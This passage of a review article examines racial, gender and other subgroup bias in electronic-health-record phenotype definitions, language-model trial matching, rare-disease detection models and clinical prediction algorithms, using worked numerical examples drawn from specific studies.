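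The larger problem is usually which patients the definition finds. Suppose half of the group's 100 cases are severe, and the definition finds 45 of the 50 severe cases but only 15 of the 50 mild ones, because mild cases seldom reach a hospital. Severe cases then make up 75% of the group's cohort members. If half of everyone else's cases are also severe, and the definition finds 90% of both their severe and mild cases, the disease will look much worse in the group even though its true severity is the same. A study of Crohn's in Black patients that used either of the hospital definitions would run this risk.

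*Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* shows how hard it is to interpret a real shift in a cohort's racial and ethnic makeup. The study took place in an American safety-net health system, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Of its 829 breast cancer patients, 29% were Hispanic and 30% were Black. A database query identified 123 possible trial candidates, of whom 39% were Hispanic and 27% were Black. The query may have missed eligible Black patients, or fewer of them may have had the cancer type and stage the trial required. Only a review of the patients the query left out could show which explanation is right.

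### Classifiers and probability cut-offs

In *Characterizing subgroup performance of probabilistic phenotype algorithms within older adults*, Banda, Shah and Periyakoil (2022) tested classifiers at Stanford for dementia, mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, using records of 3.1 million patients.

The APHRODITE software does not need hand-labelled charts. It treats patients as cases if their records contain a code or keyword that suggests they have the condition, and trains a classifier on the data recorded before that entry first appeared. The classifier can then find people with a similar history but no such entry. For Parkinson's disease, searching for keywords alone found 79.5% of the patients identified by a published rule-based definition. Adding everyone the classifier scored above 90% probability raised this to 94.5%.

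To look for racial differences, Banda and colleagues trained the classifiers on all patients together, on equal numbers from each racial group, on one group only, and on every group but one. They never gave the classifiers race as an input. They then measured how much each version's accuracy and sensitivity varied across racial groups. When they trained on a single group and tested on the others, accuracy varied by less than 8% for dementia and Alzheimer's disease and by up to 27% for the other conditions. Across the whole study, the variation ranged from 3% to 30%, and they conclude that the differences are neither widespread nor consistent. Training on equal numbers from each group didn't reduce the differences much.

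The 30% figure is probably higher than a hospital would see, because it includes models that nobody would deploy, such as one trained only on Native American patients. But the performance of models trained on all patients also varied considerably by race for mild cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease.

Some of that variation is probably noise. Native Americans made up 0.23% of the 6,644 Parkinson's cases, or about 15 people. The test set held a quarter of all patients, including about four Native American cases and roughly 22 Black cases. With only four cases, one more missed patient lowers sensitivity by 25 percentage points. Dementia and Alzheimer's disease, the two stable conditions, had about twice as many cases overall but a similar racial mix, so the number of cases from each group may matter more than the group's share of cases.

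The study may also understate the problem. Its reference standard was a set of rule-based definitions, so a classifier is scored as correct when it misses the same patients as the rules. The researchers excluded patients of unknown race, who made up 19–23% of the cases and may well include many people with little hospital contact. They also matched each case to one person without the condition, so half of the test patients were cases. Precision would be much lower in an ordinary population, where far fewer people have these conditions.

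### Algorithms that infer gender

Some algorithms assign patients to a demographic group instead of a disease cohort. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 algorithms that infer gender from health records, mostly to find transgender patients for research. Researchers build these algorithms because records seldom state a patient's gender. In one study of 1.5 million patients at Mass General Brigham, 20% had an entry for gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In Ontario primary care, 0.8% of patients had an entry for gender identity.

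Nearly all of the algorithms are rules that combine diagnosis codes, hormone prescriptions, surgical procedures, and words in the notes. Eleven of the 20 studies reported only precision, and two reported no validation at all. Four studies that checked sensitivity by chart review put it at 97% or higher. Two studies compared an algorithm with what patients had reported about themselves, and the results were very different:

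| Setting | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fenway Health, a Boston clinic specialising in care for sexual and gender minorities | 87% | 89% |
| Veterans Health Administration | 34% | 48% |

These were different algorithms in different places, but the gap has an obvious cause. A chart reviewer sees the same record as the algorithm, so both miss a patient who has never told a doctor that she is transgender, and the sensitivity looks excellent because they agree. Two of the four chart-review studies also reviewed only patients whom a screen, such as a keyword search, had already picked out.

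The true precision of the diagnosis codes may be higher than 48%, because self-report is also incomplete. More than half of the veterans with a relevant code didn't report a transgender or gender-diverse identity, possibly for fear of stigma.

Errors can also be larger for some patients within the group. An algorithm for HIV clinics in the Bronx was significantly less accurate for Hispanic people, and its developers suggest this is because the clinics record less about immigrants and people who don't speak English.

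A poorly defined cohort can also mislead doctors. Gronsbell and colleagues describe a study of insurance claims that linked hormone therapy in transgender women to aggressive prostate cancer. Critics pointed out that the codes used to identify transgender women can also match people being treated for prostate cancer. Only 31.5% of the people identified as transgender women had a record of hormone therapy, compared with 71% in similar datasets.

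Gronsbell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop inferring gender from records and work on better ways of asking patients. They also warn that a list of transgender patients is dangerous in a hostile political climate. Their case is strong for future data, but without inference, researchers using past records could not identify most transgender patients. Gronsbell and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call inference a pragmatic response to missing data.

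### Definitions written by a language model

Writing a phenotype definition takes experts a long time, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write a short program that scores each patient for high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs. They ran the program on patients whose charts a physician had reviewed, showed the model up to 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and asked for a better version. They repeated this for up to 10 rounds.

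The finished program is short enough to read, and it shows how a sparse record lowers a score. A patient gets 0.31 for at least two high readings while on three blood-pressure drugs, 0.07 for an average diastolic pressure above 80 and 0.12 for an average systolic pressure above 140. Someone on three drugs who averages 150/90 scores 0.19 if the record holds only one high reading since the third drug was started. A second high reading raises the score to 0.50, so at a cut-off of 0.3, one extra visit decides whether this patient is in the cohort.

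After the researchers tuned it, the program had an AUROC of 0.94 on 300 held-out test patients.

| Patients | Cases / total | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 26 / 70 | 0.929 | 0.822 |
| Black men | 13 / 37 | 0.917 | 0.862 |
| White women | 17 / 97 | 0.966 | 0.824 |
| White men | 15 / 69 | 0.981 | 0.903 |
| Other women | 1 / 16 | 0.965 | 0.456 |
| Other men | 1 / 11 | 0.823 | 0.329 |

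Aldeia and colleagues focus on the last column, where Black women and white women score lowest among the larger groups. But that measure rises with prevalence, and ranking patients at random would score about 0.37 for Black women and 0.18 for white women. Their nearly equal scores therefore mean that the program did better for white women. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and Black patients score 0.04 to 0.06 lower on it than white patients of the same sex.

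With so few cases, each of those gaps is about the size of its standard error or smaller, so the data can't show whether they are real. The figures for "other" patients describe how the program ranked one woman and one man.

The study also leaves out the people most likely to be missed, those who seldom see a doctor. Every patient had at least five outpatient visits over three or more years, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would handle people with fewer visits.

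### Language models that match patients to trials

Language models can also read the chart directly. In trial matching, a model compares a patient's notes and codes with a trial's eligibility criteria, often one criterion at a time. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) notes a lack of bias analyses and diverse datasets in this field, so subgroup results are still scarce.

*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) warns that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible. This matters a great deal for patients with thin records, and the harm grows with the number of criteria. If a trial has 20 independent criteria and an eligible patient's record has a 98% chance of confirming each one, 67% of such patients will have all 20 confirmed. If the chance is 95%, only 36% will, so a three-point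 difference in documentation leads to a 31-point difference in the share of eligible patients who are invited.

The largest test with subgroup results involved 3,804 cancer patients. According to CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026), Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues used language models to extract facts from the records, then checked eligibility with fixed logical rules. Measured against the judgement of two oncologists, the system had an F1 score of 0.82 and a sensitivity of about 84%. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap of more than 10 points in F1 between groups would be a concern. The largest gap was about 7 points, between white and Black patients.

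The gap in sensitivity between groups can be larger than the gap in F1. If precision were 80% in both groups, F1 scores of 0.82 for white patients and 0.75 for Black patients would correspond to sensitivities of 84% and 71%. The system would then miss 16% of eligible white patients and 29% of eligible Black patients.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to fragmented and missing records, not to the model. Missing structured data accounted for 28% of the system's errors and often led it to reject eligible patients. CancerNetwork adds that the system may widen the disparity because it flags incomplete data instead of inferring eligibility. Whether the fault lies in the record or the model, the effect on a patient who never hears about a trial is much the same. The lead author co-founded Massive Bio, the company behind the system.

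*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* tests whether nine models react to a patient's identity. For each of 58 trial protocols, the researchers wrote 15 patient descriptions and produced 34 versions of each, identical except for labels such as race, gender, income or sexual orientation. Most labels changed the score on a five-point eligibility scale by less than 0.05, but describing the patient as homeless lowered it by 0.12. The homeless label also lowered the models' ratings of how well the patient would adhere to the trial by 0.60, and of the patient's resources by 0.72. If a hospital asked a model to rank candidates by how likely they were to complete a trial, homeless people would therefore rank lower.

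The experiment held the clinical details constant, so it measures prejudice in the narrow sense. It can't detect the harm the cancer study points to, where clinical details are missing more often for one group.

Tests on narrower reading tasks suggest that models perform about equally well across groups when the text states the answer. In *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, the model identified blood clots in the lung from 200 radiology reports with an F1 score of 0.97 for both women and men. It scored 0.82 for patients aged 90 or over, but there were only ten of them. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* compared several sizes of Llama, Meta's open model, at classifying symptoms from notes. The 70-billion-parameter version performed consistently across sex and race, while the 3-billion-parameter version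 had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Several of the subgroups were very small, but a hospital that chooses a small model to save money or keep data on its own computers should check how it performs across groups.

Software can also find patients whom manual recruitment misses. *AI-driven chart review accurately identifies potential rare disease trial participants* (2026), a release from Cleveland Clinic and the software company Dyania Health, describes a search for people with a type of heart failure caused by protein deposits. In one week the system screened 1,476 patients, and clinicians confirmed 30 matches, 29 of whom routine recruitment had not found. Of the 30, 36.6% were Black, compared with 7.1% of the patients found by routine screening, and 60% already had a heart failure specialist, compared with 92.8% of the routine group. This suggests that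 the groups differed because recruiters who rely on specialist clinics find patients who have already reached a specialist, whereas the software searched the whole health system.

The numbers are small, since 36.6% of 30 is 11 people, and the routine percentages would fit a group of only 14. The release doesn't give sensitivity by race, so the system may still have missed eligible Black patients. Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Dyania. *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that the clinic has nevertheless made the software available to all its investigators, and that a clinician always makes the final decision on eligibility. Clinicians can remove people the software wrongly included, but they don't see those it wrongly left out unless someone samples the patients it excluded.

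Even a perfect matcher would exclude some groups more than others if the trial's criteria do. *How exclusion criteria can hinder eligibility for lung cancer studies* compared the exclusion criteria of registered lung cancer trials with the other illnesses in patients' records. The paper argues for more flexible criteria, because illnesses more common in some racial and ethnic groups can rule out patients who would benefit from a trial. According to the paper, the true exclusion rate for minority patients is probably higher than its estimate, since some doctors also assume that Asian or Latino patients are unsuitable and never refer them.

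## Why rare diseases are hard to find in records

The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Thousands of diseases qualify, and *A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* (Jordan, Vy and Do, 2023) cites an estimate that 1 in 16 people has at least one. But a hospital's records include very few patients with any single rare disease, and many of those patients have no recorded diagnosis.

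### What low prevalence does to precision

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people. A model finds 90% of those who have it and has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves out 99% of those who don't. Among a million patients, 100 have the disease and the model includes 90 of them. It also includes 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. Its precision is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

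In general, for prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity c,

precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Perfect sensitivity would raise the precision only to 1.0%. For half of the patients on the list to have the disease, the model could wrongly include only 90 of the 999,900 patients without it, which requires a specificity of 99.991%.

The usefulness of such a list depends on the test needed to confirm the diagnosis. Acute hepatic porphyria, a group of inherited disorders that cause attacks of severe pain, affects about 1 in 100,000 people. Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, put the cost of the urine test for it at about $70. Among a million people, the same model would find nine patients and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so each diagnosis would take about 1,100 tests and cost $78,000. The list would probably go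 unused if confirming the disease required a biopsy.

A model's accuracy figures can look good even when most of the people it flags have no record of the diagnosis. Jordan and colleagues built RarePT, a model that predicts rare diagnoses from a person's other diagnosis codes, age and sex. They trained it on the UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers, using 100 people with each diagnosis and 100 without, so that common diagnoses wouldn't dominate the training as they do in many foundation models for health records. They then tested it on 155 diagnoses, each recorded in fewer than 1 in 2,000 participants. The median odds ratio was 48, meaning that the odds of having the diagnosis were 48 times as high for people the model flagged as for people it didn't. But the model flagged a median of 2,135 people per diagnosis, and no diagnosis had more than 218 recorded cases, so at least about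 nine in ten people on a typical list had no record of the diagnosis. The model flagged 41% of the 436,407 participants for at least one of the 155 diagnoses, although only 5% had one on record.

### Undiagnosed patients among the controls

Some of the people RarePT flagged may have an undiagnosed rare disease. Training data for a rare disease usually label diagnosed patients as cases and everyone else as controls, so undiagnosed patients end up among the controls. A model trained on these labels learns to give low scores to records like theirs.

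The effect is strongest in groups that doctors diagnose least often. Let e be the share of ill people in a group who have a diagnosis. If diagnosis depends on nothing but the group, a model trained on recorded diagnoses learns

P(diagnosed | record) = e × P(ill | record)

If doctors have diagnosed 60% of ill people in the majority and 20% in a minority, a model trained on those diagnoses learns to give different scores to patients who are equally likely to be ill. Patients whose records imply a 50% chance of having the disease would score 30% in the majority and 10% in the minority, so a cut-off of 20% would include only the majority patients. This happens only if the model can tell the groups apart, which is often possible from records.

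As with the Crohn's disease definitions, testing the model against the same diagnoses won't reveal the problem. Suppose 100 people in the minority have the disease and 20 of them have been diagnosed. The model finds 16 of those 20 but only 20 of the other 80. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity is 36%. The 20 undiagnosed patients it found count as false positives, so a developer who tries to improve the measured precision will remove them.

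Jordan and colleagues estimated the number of undiagnosed cases using blood tests that the UK Biobank ran on participants at enrollment. Doctors had not ordered these tests and generally never saw the results. For 32 rare diagnoses with a relevant test, the researchers treated undiagnosed people with a normal result as true controls and measured how often RarePT wrongly flagged them. They then compared the number of other undiagnosed people RarePT flagged with the number expected from this error rate. For example, if 1,000 false positives are expected among 100,000 people and RarePT flags 1,400, the extra 400 suggest undiagnosed disease. If RarePT detects half of all cases, this implies about 800 undiagnosed cases in total.

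By this method, an estimated 83% of cases were undiagnosed for the median diagnosis, and undiagnosed cases outnumbered diagnosed ones for 20 of the 32 diagnoses. This estimate depends on RarePT having the same error rate in people with normal and abnormal blood results. In the example, an error rate of 1.4% instead of 1% among people with abnormal results would account for all 400 extra flags. People with abnormal results may well have other illnesses that resemble the rare one, so 83% could be too high, but the estimate is still good evidence that many controls are not healthy.

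Jordan and colleagues describe RarePT as robust across racial and ethnic groups. Their evidence is that it also worked on 3.3 million patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, whose racial mix differs from that of the British volunteers. They don't compare racial groups within either dataset.

### Similarity over medical concept vectors

Two patients with the same rare disease may have few recorded symptoms in common, so some researchers compare the meanings of symptoms instead of looking for identical terms. Chen, Faviez and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Similar Patients Through Medical Concept Embedding from Electronic Health Records*, did this for ciliopathies at the Necker children's hospital in Paris. Ciliopathies are inherited disorders of the tiny hair-like structures on cells, and they often damage the kidneys. The researchers trained software on 2.5 million clinical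 notes to give each word a vector, then averaged word vectors to get a vector for each medical concept. To compare patients A and B, the software takes each concept a in A's record, finds the most similar concept b in B's, and averages the results:

S(A→B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_b cos(a, b)

Here |A| is the number of concepts in A's record. The final score is the average of S(A→B) and S(B→A). The researchers also tried giving some concepts more weight than others.

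One study pooled 79 ciliopathy patients with 200 patients who had other kidney diseases, and ranked everyone by average similarity to the diagnosed ciliopathy patients. The best weighted method with concept vectors put 21 ciliopathy patients in the top 30, compared with 16 for the best method without them. The AUROC was about 0.7 for both.

The result looks strong partly because 28% of the pool had a ciliopathy. The top 30 contained 27% of the ciliopathy patients and 4.5% of the others. The team's next study had one case for every 241 controls. At that ratio, the same rates would give a precision of about 2.4%.

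In *Performance and clinical utility of a new supervised machine-learning pipeline*, Faviez, Vincent and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to find ciliopathy caused by a single gene, NPHP1, using 30 cases and 7,231 controls with kidney disease. At 90% specificity, the best version had a sensitivity of 86%. A simple version that recorded only whether each symptom was present reached 82%, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so measuring similarity between symptoms added little.

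One of the better versions consistently missed five patients. Three of them had only one document at Necker because other hospitals followed them, and a fourth had visited only for heart surgery before his kidney transplant. For four of the five, the notes described symptoms consistent with the disease, but in words the extraction software didn't recognise. The researchers had also excluded 27 of the 57 eligible patients, who had come to Necker only for a transplant and had no earlier symptoms on record there. If those 27 count as missed, the best sensitivity falls from 86% to about 45%.

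An expert also reviewed 40 controls whom the model had classified as cases. Ten had conditions related to ciliopathies. Six of these ten had confirmed or suspected polycystic kidney disease, which is a ciliopathy, but they had been labeled as controls because the database that supplied the cases did not include that disease.

### Testing patients for porphyria

Two American teams offered tests to patients whom their models had flagged for possible acute hepatic porphyria, which takes an average of 15 years to diagnose. Alnylam makes givosiran, a drug that can prevent attacks of the disease. The company helped fund both projects, and its employees co-wrote papers from each.

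Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning*, used the records of about 205,000 patients at Oregon Health & Science University. They confirmed porphyria from the charts in 30 of the 47 patients with a porphyria code. They assumed everyone else was negative, which is the labelling problem described above. They removed features that would reveal a doctor's suspicion of the disease, such as porphyria tests, and trained a model to rank patients by how closely they resembled the 30. They then reviewed the 100 highest-ranked patients whose charts never mentioned porphyria, and found 22 with fitting symptoms and no other explanation.

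Hersh and colleagues tried to test those 22. They couldn't reach a clinician for six, and clinicians declined on behalf of three more. Others didn't reply or dropped out, which left seven, and all seven tested negative. The team had estimated the model's average precision at 6%, about 400 times what random selection would give. If each of the seven had a 6% chance of being positive, all seven would test negative about 65% of the time (0.94⁷). The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model works.

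*Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records* (Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues, 2023) split the task between two models at the University of California's San Francisco and Los Angeles medical centers. The referral model predicted which patients with abdominal pain doctors would refer for porphyria testing, using 747 referred patients and 99,849 others. The diagnosis model predicted who would test positive, using 72 confirmed cases and 347 people who had tested negative. Using people who tested negative as controls solves the labelling problem for the diagnosis model. But the referral model learns doctors' habits, so it will give low scores to the kinds of patients doctors seldom refer.

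The researchers contacted 372 patients to whom the models gave at least a 10% chance of referral and a 50% chance of testing positive. Only ten completed the test, and all were negative. The team had expected 14 new cases if a fifth of the flagged patients took part, or about 17% of those tested. At that rate, all ten tests would be negative about 15% of the time, so the models are probably less precise than the team hoped, though ten tests are too few to be sure. The team invited only patients who had opted into research and had an online messaging account, which probably left out many people with little contact with the hospitals.

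Bhasuran and colleagues also report that the models could have identified 71% of known cases before the year of diagnosis, an average of 1.2 years earlier. This result is probably too favourable, because they had retrained the final models on all the data, including the patients used for this test.

The researchers acknowledge that the porphyria models cannot find anyone whose chance of diagnosis within the health system is close to zero, such as people who can't afford the many visits a diagnosis takes, people who move between health systems, and young women whose doctors dismiss their pain. The confirmed cases were disproportionately non-Hispanic white women, so the models learned mainly how porphyria appears in the records of patients like them. The researchers report performance by medical center but not by race.

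### SHEPHERD and simulated patients

For most rare diseases, no hospital has even 30 cases. Few-shot learning trains a model to handle a disease after seeing only a few examples of it, or none. *Few shot learning for phenotype-driven diagnosis of patients with rare genetic diseases* (Alsentzer, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SHEPHERD, a model from a Harvard laboratory that does this with a knowledge graph, a network that records which genes, symptoms and diseases researchers have linked. SHEPHERD learned in two stages. It first learned a vector for each gene, symptom and disease by predicting the links in the graph. It then learned to combine a patient's symptoms into one vector that lies close to the responsible gene, the disease and other patients with the same gene and disease.

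The second stage used more than 40,000 simulated patients with over 2,000 rare diseases. Software generated each patient's symptoms and candidate genes from medical knowledge. Because each patient was simulated with a known disease, the labels are correct and no undiagnosed patients are hidden among the controls. The team could also release the model without exposing anyone's records. For gene finding, a 2024 preprint added two cohorts of real patients to the training data. The project's web page, Zitnik Lab's *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*, describes training on simulated patients alone.

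The main test of SHEPHERD used 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose. The patients had 299 diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one of them. When given an expert's shortlist, averaging 13 candidate genes, SHEPHERD ranked the correct gene first for 40% of patients. With longer lists, averaging 244 genes, it did so for 21%.

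SHEPHERD can also retrieve similar patients. For each patient in the network, it ranked 146 people by similarity from MyGene2, a website where families with rare genetic conditions share health information. The top-ranked person had the same causal gene as the patient 11.5% of the time. On average, the top five contained 31% of the people with the same gene, compared with about 3% under random ranking. In four cases that the researchers examined closely, the best match with the same gene had only 8–27% of the patient's recorded symptoms.

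SHEPHERD's performance at finding genes did not differ significantly by clinical site, presenting symptoms or year of evaluation, and it did not depend on how many symptoms a patient had on record. The project's page suggests that SHEPHERD can therefore minimise performance gaps between patient groups, but comparing sites, disease areas and years can't rule out gaps by race or income. Every patient in the test had also received a genetic diagnosis at a specialist programme, and the average patient had 24 recorded symptoms. Someone with a three-line chart at a local clinic is a much harder case. Simulated patients may also reproduce gaps in medical knowledge, because a symptom never documented in some population won't appear in the simulation.

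Other recent systems have a similar limitation. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (2025) starts with one standard case per disease, taken from reference databases. It creates more cases by blending these or by replacing some symptoms with broader or unrelated ones.

In a 2025 study of patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, two large language models found the diagnosis for 13.3% and 10.0% of them, compared with a historical rate of 5.6% for clinical review, according to VUMC's *AI tools could shorten 'diagnostic odyssey' for patients with rare diseases* (2025). Neither model found a diagnosis for most patients.

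### Look-Alikes: finding another doctor

Hospitals already use Epic's Look-Alikes tool, which connects doctors treating similar patients and leaves the diagnosis to them. Allegheny Health Network's *AHN Becomes First Health Network in Western Pennsylvania to Utilize New Data* (2024) describes how it works. A doctor enters the patient's unusual symptoms and other health indicators, known allergies and demographic information. The software searches Epic's pooled dataset, Cosmos, for matches and lets the doctors contact each other. If it finds no match, it suggests similar searches. A doctor who later makes a diagnosis can tag the patient's record with the disease, which makes the case easier for others to find.

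In 2024, Allegheny, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, adopted an Epic search tool that connects providers caring for patients with rare conditions. At the time, the tool covered symptoms of 37 rare diseases and searched the records of 257 million patients. Salem Health enrolled its clinicians by default but let them opt out (Clarke 2024, *New Epic search tool connects providers caring for rare conditions*). Automatic enrolment should increase the number of doctors available to answer colleagues' questions.

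Neither Epic nor outside researchers appear to have published an evaluation of Look-Alikes, either overall or by subgroup, so nobody outside the company can say how often the matches are right or whether they are worse for Black patients or people with short records. The conversation between doctors guards against bad matches, because either doctor can notice that the cases differ. But it doesn't help a patient whose doctor never suspects a rare disease and so never opens the tool. Undiagnosed patients are also less likely to have a tagged record that others can find.

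### Amyloidosis models compared by race

Transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, the protein-deposit heart disease for which Cleveland Clinic's software found trial candidates, is more common in many Black communities in the United States. Black patients are also more likely to be diagnosed late or not at all. In *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) compared four models at Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in the Chicago area, and examined three of them for racial bias.

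The researchers confirmed 240 cases from biopsies or heart scans and matched each by age, sex and year of heart ultrasound to 19 other patients with heart failure, so that 5% of the sample had the disease. They then dropped 1,432 patients for whom at least one of the ultrasound-based models gave no usable prediction, often because of poor images. That left 176 cases, 59 of them in Black patients, and 3,192 controls.

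| Model | What it uses | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huda | Diagnosis codes | 0.49 | 34% | 5% |
| Mayo score | Age, sex, high blood pressure, ultrasound measurements | 0.79 | 65% | 20% |
| EchoNet-LVH | Ultrasound video | 0.88 | 57% | 66% |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | Ultrasound video | 0.92 | 85% | 34% |

The Huda model, the only one that used diagnosis codes alone, did no better than chance. Restricting the test to patients with at least 50 visits raised its AUROC only to 0.56, so short records were not the main cause. Its developers built it for the non-inherited form of the disease, which may partly explain the result. Hourmozdi and colleagues dropped it before the bias analysis, so their study did not measure racial gaps in a model that a hospital could run on codes alone.

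For the other three, they checked equal selection rates, equal precision and equal opportunity (measured by the share of true cases missed), expressing each as a ratio to the result for white patients. They gave the most weight to missed cases because Black patients are already underdiagnosed, and used a 20% threshold to judge whether a gap was unfair. The table shows their results for white and Black patients, with the share of non-cases wrongly flagged calculated from the specificities.

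| Model | Sensitivity, white / Black | Wrongly flagged, white / Black | Ratio of share flagged | Ratio of precision | Ratio of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | 64% / 68% | 14% / 14% | 1.55 | 3.44 | 0.90 |
| EchoNet-LVH | 56% / 54% | 1% / 4% | 3.85 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 83% / 88% | 8% / 18% | 2.91 | 1.85 | 0.68 |

All three models met the criterion for missed cases among Black patients, and Hourmozdi and colleagues conclude that the risk of harm from racial bias is low. The large ratios for share flagged and precision mostly reflect the difference in prevalence, about 20% among Black patients and 4% among white patients. For example, the Mayo score has almost the same error rates in both groups, but its precision is more than three times as high for Black patients.

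EchoGo found a larger share of the cases among Black patients, but it also wrongly flagged 18% of Black patients without the disease, over twice the rate for white patients. This difference means more unnecessary scans and worry for Black patients, and none of the three ratios isolates it. Some of these false positives may be real cases. The controls had heart failure, but most had never had a definitive test for amyloidosis, and Black patients are more likely to have gone undiagnosed. Correctly flagging an undiagnosed patient would lower the model's specificity in the table. EchoGo may instead be mistaking other causes of thickened heart muscle for amyloidosis, and only testing the flagged patients could show which explanation is right.

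The comparison also excludes patients without a usable prediction, including 64 of the 240 confirmed cases. If EchoGo missed all 64, its overall sensitivity would be 62% instead of 85%, and the racial gap could change in either direction. The results for other groups are very uncertain because the published sensitivities imply only five Hispanic cases and nine among patients of other or unknown race. Three of the study's authors work for Ultromics, which makes EchoGo.

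## What studies have found about bias in clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an outcome such as death, readmission or cancer recurrence. Once a hospital sets a threshold and acts on every patient who scores above it, the model defines a cohort, just as a phenotype definition does. The best-known case of racial bias in medical software involved such a cohort, a list of patients chosen for extra help.

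### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program that affected millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

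The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems used that prediction as a measure of need. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Their lower costs therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

An invented example shows how much the choice of prediction target can matter. Suppose each chronic condition adds $4,000 a year to a White patient's costs but only $3,000 to a Black patient's, and the software predicts every patient's costs correctly. A programme accepts anyone with predicted costs of at least $12,000, so a White patient qualifies with three conditions but a Black patient needs four. In a population of 800 White and 200 Black patients, 10% of each group have exactly three conditions and 5% have four or more. The programme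 accepts 120 White and 10 Black patients, so 7.7% of those accepted are Black. If the software instead predicted the number of conditions, again correctly, and the programme accepted everyone with at least three, it would accept 120 White and 30 Black patients, and 20% would be Black.

An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would show no error for either group in this example. The 2019 team found the bias because they compared the scores with patients' health.

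In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer warned that developers who are careless about what they learn from past records will "teach algorithms bad lessons". *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, which he co-wrote with Obra, Singh and colleagues, found evidence of systematic bias in the development of 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and rules that doctors use to standardise care. The team also notes that such instruments often reduce disparities by standardising good practice. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since 2019 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, an American health policy organisation.

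### How often researchers look for bias, and how often they find it

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unequal outcomes*, Michael Colacci and colleagues in Toronto reviewed 91 studies that tested clinical machine-learning models for bias. Nearly three-quarters reported bias, mostly against disadvantaged groups. Almost two-thirds considered race, but few considered income, language or combinations such as race and sex.

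That proportion doesn't describe clinical models in general, because the review covered only studies that had checked for bias. Researchers may be more likely to check, and to publish, where they expect a gap between groups. Most developers don't check. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies published up to February 2026. Only eight reported performance by demographic group, used a formal fairness measure or tried to reduce bias. Another eight discussed disparities without doing any of these, and 105 (87%) did not address the subject. Those 105 include at least five of the 21 studies that had reached clinical use or testing in real care. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a similar finding for surgery, from a review in which only five of 84 studies of decision support reported any equity analysis.

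*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), the newest review, covers diagnostic models, many of which use images instead of health records. Alluhaibi searched for papers that mentioned bias, fairness or disparity and read 250 of them in full. Even among these, 92 had no results by demographic or physical subgroup. Of the 87 records in the final review, only seven described any monitoring of fairness after deployment. On two large sets of chest X-rays, the reported gaps in sensitivity between groups defined by sex, age or race ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points. Alluhaibi did not calculate an average gap across studies because the five best-documented ones defined disparity too differently to combine.

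Researchers disagree widely on how to define fairness. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025) reviewed 41 studies and found 62 fairness metrics, only one of which measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions made with the model do patients more good than harm. The number of models counted as biased therefore depends on which metric each team chose.

In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Lucas and colleagues compared four algorithms that predicted readmission within 30 days of surgery for colorectal cancer, using data from 112,077 patients. AUROC and both kinds of error differed significantly between racial groups for every algorithm. They also applied the four-fifths rule, a screening test from American employment law that flags a model if one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 80% of another's. The models passed for Black and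 White patients and failed only for the "Other" category, which held less than 6% of patients and may have included people whose race was recorded wrongly. But the rule only requires roughly similar rates of favourable predictions, so a model can pass it and still miss many more readmissions in one group. The significance tests are not much more helpful, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

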